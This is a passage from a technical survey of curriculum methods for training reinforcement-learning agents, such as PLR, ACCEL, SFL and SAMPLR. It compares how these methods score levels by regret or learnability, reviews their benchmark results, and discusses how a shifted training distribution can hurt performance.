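POET, an earlier method, trains walking robots while evolving their terrain, but it looks for terrain on which they get low returns, as a crash search would. To avoid terrain that is too hard, it needs a handwritten rule that accepts only terrain with a return between 50 and 300. ACCEL's score has a similar effect without a rule for each environment.

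The agent's success rate on ACCEL's buffer is a poor measure of its typical-case performance, because the selection removes levels that the agent reliably solves. The share of crashes in a falsification run is a similarly poor measure of typical-case performance.

### Mazes and walking terrain

The 2022 experiments trained agents on 15 × 15 mazes and tested them on mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, where an episode could last more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL solved 53% of the episodes and the robust version of PLR solved 25%. All other methods failed. The successful agents had learned to follow the wall on their left, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. On mazes of 101 × 101 tiles, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8%, compared with 4% for both PLR and training on random levels.

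A second test used a simulated two-legged robot that walks over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. The experimenters defined extreme terrain by three thresholds, for stump height, pit width and roughness, and drew 1,000 levels that exceeded all three. They trained ten agents per method and compared ACCEL and PLR with ALP-GMM, a method that favours settings on which the agent's return is changing fastest:

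| Test terrain | ACCEL | PLR | ALP-GMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme | 12% | 1% | 2% |
| Standard hard course | 65% | 21% | 20% |
| Pits only | 61% | 20% | 58% |
| Stairs only, absent from training | 12% | 2% | 1% |

The result on extreme terrain comes closer to measuring robustness than an average over the whole parameter space would. But the thresholds reflect what looks hard to a person, and an agent may do worse on some terrain that doesn't meet them. ACCEL also failed 88% of the extreme levels. On six very hard types of terrain from POET, its average success rate was between 0 and 12%, although it used a small fraction of POET's computation and trained one general agent instead of a specialist for each level.

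An ablation, in which researchers remove parts of a method to see what each contributes, separated the effect of editing from that of simple starting levels:

| Version | Average success on 12 mazes | Average return on six walking tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PLR | 0.71 | 103 |
| PLR with editing | 0.88 | 141 |
| ACCEL, with editing and simple starts | 0.90 | 203 |

Editing accounts for almost all of the gain in the mazes, but on the walking tests more than half of the gain comes from starting with simple levels. Another maze experiment replaced each edited level with an extra random one. After 10,000 updates, the average success rate was 0.58 without editing and 0.79 with it, so the benefit didn't come simply from testing more levels. An editor trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.74, slightly worse than random edits.

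### How much easy levels explain

The 2022 ablation did not include a version with simple levels but no editing or replay. Gilewicz and colleagues included one in their 2026 benchmark of 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots, using random terrain with every feature reduced to a tenth of its usual size. Another version draws a random difficulty for each level. Terrain-CL, a method from robotics practice, makes terrain harder when at least half of a group of robots succeed and easier when they travel too little.

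The random tests used terrain at a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out tests used regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks, which none of the methods trained on. These are the success rates on two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour:

| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random levels | 35% | 30% | 21% | 22% |
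| Easy random levels | 62% | 39% | 60% | 28% |
| Mixed random levels | 61% | 43% | 36% | 34% |
| Robust PLR | 46% | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 45% | 55% | 38% |
| Terrain-CL | 62% | 46% | 60% | 43% |

On random terrain, training on easy levels alone did at least as well as ACCEL on both robots. The test terrain was also fairly easy, which makes this result less surprising. On held-out terrain, ACCEL had a higher average than training on easy levels alone on all five robots, so starting with easy levels doesn't explain its whole advantage. Robust PLR drew its new levels at full difficulty, which probably put it at a disadvantage against ACCEL.

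Gilewicz and colleagues also counted how often each method was best or not significantly worse than the best, across 20 combinations of robot and test. Terrain-CL achieved this 13 times and ACCEL 11 times, but robust PLR and uniform random levels never did. Terrain-CL has no regret score or buffer, so its results are a good reason to doubt that methods need to estimate regret to do well on these robots. On Go1 and Barkour, the agents were still improving when training ended, so longer runs could change the ranking.

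On every robot in the benchmark except Spot, the methods that did best on the worst quarter of the random levels were also among the best on average across all the random levels. This is some evidence of robustness, since better average performance in this benchmark didn't come at the expense of the hardest levels.

### Rare levels and the wrong goal

Regret can matter more when an agent does well on most training levels for the wrong reason. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always heads for that corner does well in training.

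If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in one level in 10,000, ignoring the cheese lowers average return by at most 0.0001. Domain randomization may never correct such a small error. A search for high regret strongly favors these levels, because the mouse misses almost all of the achievable return in them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return under any deployment distribution over the same levels. Low worst-case regret would therefore guarantee good typical-case performance, even with an unknown deployment distribution. The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. If it can't, some regret may be unavoidable, as in the example with policies A to D, and the guarantee is weaker. The guarantee also requires the reward to be correct on the rare levels.

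In grid-world experiments, the regret-based methods ignored the true goal less often than domain randomization did, but they didn't eliminate the problem.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods keep the replay loop and change the score. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds a novelty measure to PLR and ACCEL so that they favour levels that lead the agent into unfamiliar situations. *TRACED* (2025) adds the error in predicting what happens next and an estimate of how much training on one level helps with others. It beat robust PLR, ACCEL and the novelty method in mazes and on walking terrain, with half as many training updates.

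Mead and colleagues found that replay methods fail in larger environments because they depend on generating levels at random. Their method instead builds a level while the agent explores it, so the generator gets feedback much sooner than PAIRED's adversary does.

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that most methods of this kind work only with a few parameters and a smooth parameter space. In their method, DiCode, a language model edits the program code that defines a level. An edit can, for example, give the agent better equipment at the start or change the rules of combat. DiCode still uses PLR's formula to choose which levels to replay, but scores levels by learnability.

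They tested DiCode on Craftax, a survival game in which the agent must gather resources and make tools before it can explore further. On 1,024 new worlds from the game's own generator, DiCode's average return was 48.6, compared with 41.6 for the best competing method, ordinary training without a curriculum. PLR could choose only among random seeds, which changed the layout of the world but not the skills it required.

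The language model was useful only when it had information about the agent. DiCode's average return fell to 41.1 when the model received neither the agent's results nor the level to be edited. The return was 42.8 when the model could set only a goal for each level and could not change the world or its rules.

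## An audit of level scoring and a test on the worst levels

Robust PLR and ACCEL keep the levels with the highest scores, so they depend on those scores being right. Rutherford and colleagues found that the two usual stand-ins for regret, positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo, mostly fail to pick out levels that an agent can learn from. They also proposed a training method that scores levels by learnability and a robustness test that measures each agent on its own worst levels.

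### Scores and success on 2,500 levels

The audit used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal on an 11 × 11 m map without hitting anything. Walls can fill up to 60% of the map. The robot receives only lidar distances up to 6 m, its own speed and the direction of the goal.

Rutherford and colleagues took the best agent they had trained with PLR and maximum Monte Carlo and ran it on random levels. They selected 2,500 of these levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 100%. They then ran the agent on these again, in ten parallel copies of 512 steps each, and compared each level's average scores with its success rate.

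Both scores rose with the success rate p, with correlations of 0.61 for maximum Monte Carlo and 0.51 for positive value loss. True regret should fall as p rises. If a level is solvable and only success counts, regret is 1 − p, which gives a correlation of −1. Some levels in the lowest band may have been impossible, with a regret of zero, but even if all of them were, the correlation would be about −0.5. Learnability, p(1 − p), would have a correlation near zero here, because it rises until p = 0.5 and then falls symmetrically.

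Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability. Positive value loss correlated with it weakly, but was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered ranked alongside the useful ones.

The levels that the methods stored during training show the same problem. These figures are averages over training, and learnability can't exceed 0.25:

| Levels | Average learnability | Average success rate | Median success rate |
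| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PLR's buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR's buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL's buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL's buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
| Random levels | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

ACCEL's buffers consisted almost entirely of levels that the agent reliably solved, which ACCEL is supposed to drop. Neither method's buffer was clearly more learnable than a set of randomly drawn levels. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the last two rows come from agents trained with the new method.

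### Why poor predictions favour solved levels

Both stand-ins compare what the agent achieved with what it predicted. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the predictions are poor because a robot that sees only nearby walls can hardly tell how difficult the rest of the map is, but they did not test this separately.

A simplified case shows how inaccurate predictions could produce the observed pattern. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure 0, with no discounting, and that the agent predicts 0.7 on every level. A success beats the prediction by 0.3 and a failure adds nothing, so a level's average score is 0.3p, where p is the agent's success rate on it. A level that the agent always solves gets 0.3, the highest possible score, and one that it solves half the time gets 0.15. With correct predictions, positive value loss would equal learnability, and these two levels would score 0 and 0.25.

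Maximum Monte Carlo has a similar flaw. It gives a score of 0.3 to any level the agent has solved at least once, including levels the agent always solves, and −0.7 to any level the agent has never solved.

### Sampling for Learnability

The proposed remedy, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures success directly and makes no use of the agent's predictions when it scores a level. In the navigation experiments with one robot, it repeated three steps:

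1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the agent on each for 2,000 steps, without training on them.
2. Compute the success rate p on each level and keep the 100 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
3. Train on the kept levels for 50 updates.

In grid mazes, SFL drew 25,000 levels and kept 1,000, and half of the training levels were still random.

This takes many more simulator steps than PLR, but the steps took little time because the simulator runs thousands of levels in parallel and the scoring runs involve no learning. In the mazes, scoring took 2.2 of the 37.9 seconds in each training cycle. A full navigation run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. With a slow driving simulator, the scoring runs could easily take longer than the training.

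SFL beat PLR and random levels in navigation with one robot and with four, in the mazes, and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world whose rules and goals change from task to task. It also beat ACCEL in the three settings where ACCEL could run. With four robots, the older methods did no better than random levels. SFL used more computation in that comparison, though. A run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of graphics card.

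In navigation, the levels SFL chose tended to have many corners to steer around, but their shortest paths were only slightly longer than on other levels. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL chose tasks with fewer rules than average. SFL did not simply choose the hardest levels in either domain.

Rutherford and colleagues also tried other scores that are zero for levels the agent always or never solves. Giving every level in between the same score worked less well than p(1 − p), but still beat the older methods in navigation and XLand-Minigrid. So much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out levels at the two extremes. Moving the score's peak from 50% to 60% success worked slightly better in navigation, and moving it to 99% worked badly.

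### An oracle that used true regret

Better estimates of regret wouldn't help if high-regret levels were the wrong ones to train on. To check this, Rutherford and colleagues built an oracle, a method that uses information not normally available. It followed the same procedure as SFL but drew only solvable levels and scored them by 1 − p, which is the regret on a solvable pass-or-fail level.

In navigation with one robot, only the oracle did about as well as SFL, both on the worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. Choosing levels by regret worked when the regret was correct, which suggests that PLR and ACCEL did poorly because of how they approximate regret, not because the theory is wrong. Swapping the scores supports this, since PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of maximum Monte Carlo, and SFL got worse when it used positive value loss.

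This defence of the theory is limited because the oracle needed to know which levels were solvable. When levels were drawn without restriction, the same score did poorly, because an impossible level also has 1 − p = 1. A path-finding program can check whether a maze is solvable, but many tasks have no such check. A similar score, which falls as success rises but is zero for levels the agent never solves, matched learnability in navigation but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid.

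### The test on each agent's worst levels

Researchers had usually tested such agents on a few hand-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues instead measured conditional value at risk (CVaR), as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Run the agent for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the α% of levels with the lowest success rates, for example the worst 1%.
4. Run the agent again on the selected levels and report the average success rate from these new runs only.

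The program repeats this for every trained agent, so each agent faces the levels that are worst for it. Without the restriction to solvable levels, impossible ones could fill the worst 1%.

The rerun corrects for selection bias. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 90% on all 10,000 levels. By chance, the agent will succeed in four or fewer of ten episodes on about 1 or 2 levels, in five on about 15, and in six on about 112. The worst 100 levels are those with five or fewer successes, plus about 84 of those with six. The agent's average success rate on these 100 levels is about 58% in the original episodes, but about 90% in fresh runs.

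When levels really do differ, the rerun can overestimate the CVaR. Suppose that 100 levels have a true success rate of 50% and the other 9,900 have 90%, so the correct CVaR at 1% is 50%. Ten episodes per level aren't enough to identify all the hard levels, so about a third of the 100 selected will be ordinary levels that had bad luck. The selected levels average about 46% in the original episodes and about 64% in the rerun.

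In general, the original results are too low on average and the fresh ones too high, because the selected levels can't be worse than the true worst ones. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true value, and running more episodes per level in step 2 narrows it.

In navigation with one robot, all the methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones over a wide range of α. The level-by-level results show why the average hides this. Here are the numbers of levels in the highest and lowest of ten success bands, with success averaged over the agents trained by each method:

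| Training method | Levels with about 90–100% success | Levels with about 0–10% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFL | 9,797 | 28 |
| Oracle with true regret | 9,835 | 37 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 9,625 | 91 |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 9,459 | 85 |
| Random levels | 9,386 | 179 |

Agents trained on random levels almost always succeeded on 94% of the levels, so another method could raise the average only slightly. But there were 179 levels they almost never solved, over six times as many as for SFL's agents. Similarly, most methods did about equally well on the hand-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random ones.

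This measures robustness within one parameter space, and the result depends on that space. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls, the methods performed almost the same in the mazes, although SFL kept its lead in navigation.

### Regret that no training can remove

Even with a perfect regret score, a method can choose useless levels. In the T-shaped mazes that Beukman and colleagues describe, the agent can't tell which way to turn, so its regret stays high however long it trains. When they gave robust PLR the exact regret of each level, the agent trained almost exclusively on these mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones.

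Another of their experiments is a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The right lever earns 1 and a wrong one −1. On some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and on others the answer is hidden and all rewards are ten times as large. With a hidden answer, the best possible return is 10 and guessing averages −9.7, so regret is at least 19.7. With a visible answer, regret is never more than 2. A program that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing levels with hidden answers. The agent trained with robust PLR guessed correctly about once in 64 tries on those levels, which is the best any agent can do, but it failed on levels where it could see the answer.

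That agent still satisfies minimax regret, because its worst-case regret is as low as possible. The agent trained with ReMiDi, Beukman and colleagues' method, also satisfies it, and always pulled the right lever when the answer was visible. ReMiDi runs robust PLR for a while, then starts a new buffer that rejects levels the agent can't distinguish from earlier ones. On the remaining levels, it trains the agent only in situations that the earlier levels can't produce, so the earlier behaviour stays approximately the same. This requires knowing which situations each level can produce, which may not be possible in a complex simulator.

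Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to show the problem and acknowledge that it has seldom mattered in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that inaccurate regret estimates partly hide it. If so, fixing the estimates that Rutherford and colleagues criticise would make the problem more common. Switching to learnability isn't a complete solution either. An agent that turns at random in a T-shaped maze succeeds half the time, so the level gets the highest possible learnability score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

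### Levels that the agent has never solved

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes SFL for giving a score of zero to difficult but feasible settings that the agent has not yet solved, although a robust agent should handle them. Its method trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible. These predictions provide an estimate of the best achievable return, which is the part of regret that is normally unknown.

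Mead and colleagues found that SFL did poorly in their mazes with a key and a locked door. They suspect that an episode's final outcome carries too little information when a small share of levels requires an extra skill. They also point out that positive value loss is high when a run goes better than expected, but runs on difficult levels tend to go worse than expected.

Their own score, maximised negative advantage, is based on finding a point in the run where the agent's prospects were better than its eventual result. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.9 when it comes within sight of the goal, but then fails. If both predictions are right and the maze is deterministic, a policy that repeats the same route to that point could average 0.9, so the regret at the start is at least 0.6. The full score averages estimates of this kind over the whole run.

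PLR and ACCEL did better in ordinary mazes with this score than with either older one. In the key mazes, PLR's results went from extremely poor to the best of any existing method. But the new score also depends on the agent's predictions, and predictions that are too high can make an impossible level look promising. To prevent this, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. As with learnability, the score therefore can't identify which of those unsolved levels would be useful for training.

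### Chance and partial success

Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks with two outcomes. When chance decides the result, p(1 − p) can be high even though the agent can't improve. There is also no single success rate when returns take many values. They suggest using the variance of the returns instead, and *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* points out that learnability equals this variance when returns are 0 or 1.

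An earlier attempt suggests that the extension won't be easy. *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021) scored levels in the Procgen games by how widely the agent's returns varied. Test results improved in some games and got worse in others, and the method needed several runs per level.

Mathematics questions for language models fit the two-outcome condition better, because an answer is usually either right or wrong. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) studied training on two common question sets, GSM8K and MATH. At any given stage, the model got a large share of the questions right every time or wrong every time, and training on those wasted computation. The paper adapts SFL to choose questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

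A measured success rate can also be misleading if the agent isn't trying to reach the goal. When Mitsides and colleagues used learnability to choose levels in the survival game Craftax, agents tended to ignore the level's goal and collect easy rewards for food and resources instead. Their level generator couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was ignoring. They fixed this with a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's average return in the ordinary game.

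## Black ice and the cost of a shifted training distribution

Robust PLR, ACCEL and SFL all train an agent on levels in different proportions from those it will meet in use. This may not matter for walls, which the agent can see and steer around. But a driver can't see black ice and has to drive according to how likely it is, and a learning agent picks up that likelihood from its training levels. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) showed in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adaptive curriculum, the changing selection of levels an agent trains on, can therefore lower typical-case performance. They also proposed a correction, SAMPLR.

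### When a shift changes the best policy

In machine learning, covariate shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. Jiang and colleagues call it curriculum-induced covariate shift when the choice of training levels causes the difference. They consider it a problem only if it changes the best policy in some situation.

To see when that happens, let τ be everything the agent has observed and done so far in an episode. The agent's best guess about the level it is in comes from Bayes' rule:

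D(θ|τ) = D(θ) · P(τ|θ) / Σ D(θ′) · P(τ|θ′), summed over all θ′ in Θ

P(τ|θ) is the probability of this history on level θ. The return the agent can expect from here on is then

expected return = Σ D(θ|τ) · V(τ, θ), summed over all θ in Θ

where V(τ, θ) is the return its policy would collect from this point if the level were θ. V(τ, θ) doesn't depend on how common θ is. A curriculum that draws levels from q instead of D therefore changes only the weights, from D(θ|τ) to q(θ|τ).

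Suppose the history rules out every level except one, θ*. Then P(τ|θ) is zero for all the others, the sum in Bayes' rule has one term left, and D(θ*) cancels. The weight on θ* is 1 under both distributions, so the shift doesn't change the best policy. This requires q(θ*) to be above zero, since otherwise the agent never trains on that level.

If training covers every level that can occur in use, shifting the training distribution can change the best policy only through parameters that the agent can't infer from its history. Jiang and colleagues call these aleatoric parameters. A parameter can be hidden at one moment and known at the next. For example, the agent can't tell that there is black ice ahead until the car drives onto it.

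When another driver cuts in, the car can see the gap and the speed difference, but not whether that driver is about to brake hard. Suppose 1% of drivers who cut in brake hard, and the curriculum raises their share to 50%. If swerving is four times as common among drivers who brake hard as among those who don't, seeing a swerve should raise the estimated chance of hard braking from 1% to about 4%. A car trained on the curriculum would act as if the chance had risen from 50% to 80%, and would brake hard for swerving cars that rarely brake hard themselves. Showing it too many tight gaps would not cause this error, because the car can see the gap.

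The same reasoning explains why a shift towards rare levels can be harmless for the mouse looking for cheese. In the main proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the agent sees the whole level, so it has nothing left to guess.

The derivation is about the best possible policy, though. A real network can still get worse at levels it rarely trains on, even if it can recognise them.

### An apple or a banana

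The first experiment is a game in which the agent walks through up to eight rooms, kicking down a locked door to get from one to the next. In the last room it must eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct, and nothing in the level shows which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing.

The apple is correct in 70% of levels. Always eating it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is the better choice. The two are equal when the apple is correct in 10/13 of levels, about 77%:

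| Share of levels where the apple is correct | Always apple | Always banana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 70% (true share) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 2.0 |

A curriculum that raises the share from 70% to 80% therefore changes which choice is best. An agent that adapted to it would always eat the apple and earn 2.1 once deployed, 30% less than the best choice would earn.

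Choosing levels by regret considerably changes the share of apple and banana levels in training. If the agent always eats the banana, its regret is 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the program replays apple levels. If the agent then switches to the apple, its regret becomes 10 on banana levels, and the program replays those.

Training could in principle settle at an equilibrium, but the agent would still lose some average return. Ignoring the rooms, the minimax-regret policy eats the banana with probability 10/13, which gives a regret of about 2.3 on both kinds of level. Always eating the banana has a higher worst-case regret, 3, but also a higher average return, 3.0 instead of about 2.8.

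In the experiment, robust PLR's share of apple levels varied widely, and after 200 million steps its agents had the lowest returns of all the methods. Agents trained on random levels saw the true share of apples but struggled to get through the rooms, and their average return levelled off at about 1.0. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with true shares of 50% and 30%, the curriculum did less damage. These shares are further from 77%, so a larger shift is needed to reverse the best choice.

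### Redrawing the hidden parameters

The simplest correction, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, lets the curriculum set the visible parameters and draws the hidden ones from the deployment distribution. In the fruit game, robust PLR still chooses the rooms, but the apple is correct in 70% of the levels. Agents trained this way solved levels with more rooms and learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the fruit.

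Redrawing does no harm in this game because the correct fruit affects only the final reward, so there is no skill to practise on levels where the apple is correct. But ice changes how the car handles all the way round the track. If the program redraws the ice at its natural frequency, the car rarely skids in training and may never learn to recover.

### Real skids and resampled outcomes

SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR) keeps the icy tracks that robust PLR selects but changes the outcomes that the agent learns from. In the racing experiment it used two simulators, and at each time step it worked as follows:

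1. The main simulator has the car on the selected track, with that track's actual ice.
2. The program calculates how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the deployment distribution and the tiles the car has already driven over.
3. It copies the exact physical state of the car into the second simulator and redraws the ice on all the unvisited tiles using this probability.
4. The agent chooses an action. The second simulator computes the reward and the next state, and the agent learns from those.
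5. The main simulator carries on with the original ice.

The curriculum therefore sets how often the car gets into trouble, but the car learns what to expect next from the real odds. Robust PLR's regret estimates also use the outcomes from the second simulator.

Each track has its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with mean 1/16, or about 6%. After *a* icy tiles and *b* dry ones, the expected rate on the rest of the track is (1 + *a*)/(16 + *a* + *b*). On a track where 60% of the tiles are icy, the second simulator starts with ice on about 6% of them. After 20 tiles, 12 of them icy, the expected rate is 13/36, or 36%. After 100 tiles, 60 of them icy, it is 53%.

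A tester evaluating a finished system makes the matching correction by reweighting the results with importance sampling. OFFER, an earlier training method, also used importance sampling, but to raise the average return in a single environment rather than to make an agent robust across many. SAMPLR is closer to off-belief learning, which stops cooperating agents from developing private conventions by training them as if their partners' past actions had come from a fixed policy. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) describes the level-selecting program as a cooperating partner whose habits the agent should not learn to rely on.

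Jiang and colleagues prove that if SAMPLR reaches an equilibrium, the agent's return is within a small margin ε of the best return on every level that can occur in deployment. Training on levels drawn from the deployment distribution keeps only the average return within ε of the best, so the agent could still fail completely on very rare levels. The "best" return is the best achievable given the real odds and what the agent has seen so far. An agent that starts out expecting little ice can therefore satisfy the guarantee on an icy track.

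The proof also assumes that the agent can use its whole history when it chooses an action. The network in the racing experiment takes one image at a time and has no memory, so it can't keep count of the icy tiles. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this agent, and if its training tracks have too much ice, it may still overestimate how common ice is.

### Racing on ice

In the racing experiment, the car can neither accelerate nor brake on an icy tile, and the ice doesn't appear in the images that the agent receives. Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 5 million steps on randomly shaped tracks. They then tested them on the Formula One circuits from their 2021 study, which are longer and more complex. These are the average returns with standard errors:

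| Ice on the circuits | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with redrawn ice | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True distribution (about 6%) | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

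The top row measures typical-case performance with respect to ice. The other rows are a limited test of robustness because they cover only one kind of difficulty.

At the true ice rate, robust PLR scored 75 points less than the version with redrawn ice. The difference is more than three times its standard error, and the two methods differ only in how they choose the ice, so this is good evidence that the shift lowered performance. The evidence that robust PLR is worse than random levels is much weaker, because that difference is 38 points with a standard error of about 31.

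SAMPLR matched the redrawing method at the true rate and beat it by 120 points at 40% ice, so it improved robustness to ice without lowering typical-case performance. Jiang and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for SAMPLR's advantage at 40% and 60% ice, but the table's standard errors suggest weaker evidence. SAMPLR's lead over random levels is about 2.5 standard errors at both rates, which would normally give a p-value of a few hundredths with ten runs per method.

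The improvement is also only relative. An agent earns 1,000 points for visiting every tile and loses 0.1 per time step, so an average return of −1 at 60% ice means that SAMPLR's agents usually didn't get far.

The 2022 paper introduces the problem using the example of a car that sees too much ice in training and then drives too slowly in fair weather. In the experiment, the shift went the other way. Agents trained with uncorrected robust PLR saw less ice than they would have on random levels, and those trained with SAMPLR saw more. Jiang and colleagues think this is because regret grows with the return a good driver could achieve, which is higher on a dry track. A regret-based curriculum can therefore undersample a hazard that slows every driver. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss in performance came from expecting too little ice and how much from too little practice at handling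 skids.

### What SAMPLR requires

SAMPLR needs the deployment distribution of the hidden parameters, including how it varies with the visible ones, for example if ice is more common on some kinds of road than on others. It doesn't need the frequencies of visible parameters such as the shape of the track, which an estimate of the failure rate would also require. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution from samples when it is unknown, and warn that any bias in the estimate will carry over to the policy. Their example is an estimate of user demographics that under-represents some groups.

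The program must also reset a simulator to an exact state in the middle of a run and calculate from the history how likely each value of the hidden parameters is. Both were easy in the racing experiment, where the program knew which tiles had been icy and the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. Jiang and colleagues propose learned models for cases where this is impossible, but they didn't test SAMPLR with one. Even with a perfect copy, training took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods.

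### Later work on shifted curricula

Later methods mostly address the shifted distribution without SAMPLR's resampled outcomes. ReMiDi, which Beukman and colleagues designed for levels where the agent can only guess, keeps the minimax-regret guarantee and doesn't restore the real odds, so in the simplified fruit game its agent would still eat the apple in 3 episodes out of 13.

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) point out that SAMPLR needs direct access to the deployment distribution, whereas their method needs only a sample of levels from it. They train a generative model on 512 levels and create new ones by interpolating between pairs. In their mazes, the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, but it can use moss and lava as clues because moss tends to be near the goal and lava far from it. Other levels in the same parameter space can have the opposite pattern, so an agent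 that trains on them learns to misread the moss and lava.

On 2,048 unseen levels from the target distribution, DRED's returns were 1.2 times those of the next best method. Robust PLR and ACCEL did poorly, but they had to search the whole parameter space without the 512 sample levels. A fairer comparison is with a version of ACCEL that started from those levels. Its edits soon moved the training levels away from the target distribution, and it did significantly worse than a version that at first trained mainly on the original levels.

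Garcin and colleagues also measure the effect of a shift with the ShiftGap, which is the agent's average return on levels as the program samples them minus its average return when all the training levels count equally. If an agent averages 0.8 on the levels as sampled and 0.6 with equal weighting, the gap is 0.2. In Miner, one of the Procgen games, the original PLR did worse than uniform sampling on the training levels, and the ShiftGap matched the difference between the two methods to within measurement error.

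Work on robots has taken a similar direction. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that adaptive curricula widen the mismatch between simulated and real tasks. Its successor, *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), uses a teacher and an antagonist much like PAIRED's, but with a fixed probability it replaces the teacher's task with a reference task from the target domain. In tests where a procedural generator stood in for the real world, removing the reference tasks lowered the success rate from 81.9% to 76.4% for a wheeled robot and from 79.2% to 74.1% for a four-legged one.

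Neither DRED nor GACL separates the parameters an agent can infer from those it can't, so both keep the whole curriculum close to the target, even where Jiang and colleagues' derivation would allow it to move freely. This may still be sensible, because the derivation assumes an agent that always finds the best policy.

Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, studied whether agents keep learning when their training levels keep changing. In Kinetix, a large set of simulated physics tasks, agents trained with PLR earned higher returns in training than agents trained on random levels, but were worse at predicting which episodes would go well. In the most complex tasks, PLR kept replaying levels that the agent rarely solved. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how it predicts returns improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL,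 without changing the rules for choosing levels. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't claim that adaptive replay caused the deterioration, and they didn't test for a bias against the deployment distribution. But their results suggest that a poor score under an adaptive curriculum can come from how the network learns as well as from the choice of levels.

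## Training curricula over driving scenarios

Researchers developed PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED on mazes and simple games, where a program can easily make a new level. A driving scenario is harder to make because it needs a road, other vehicles and a destination for each vehicle. Between 2024 and 2026, three studies used these methods to train driving agents, each dealing with this difficulty in a different way. They report average results on scenarios not used in training. These averages are closer to typical-case performance than to robustness, although none of the studies weights its scenarios by how often they occur on real roads.

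### Two studies in CARLA

In *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024) trained a car to cross an intersection in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with detailed graphics and physics. They described the intersection in Scenic, a language for scenario programs that leave some values open and choose them anew for each run. Here, the open values were the car's route (straight on, left or right), the number of other vehicles, their target speed, whether they keep a safe distance and whether they obey traffic lights.

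The method is a version of REPAIRED that needs less computation. It estimates regret with maximum Monte Carlo instead of an antagonist, and an off-the-shelf optimisation program tunes the scenario generator to raise this estimate. Brunnbauer and colleagues compared it with PLR and with random scenarios alone, using three training runs per method.

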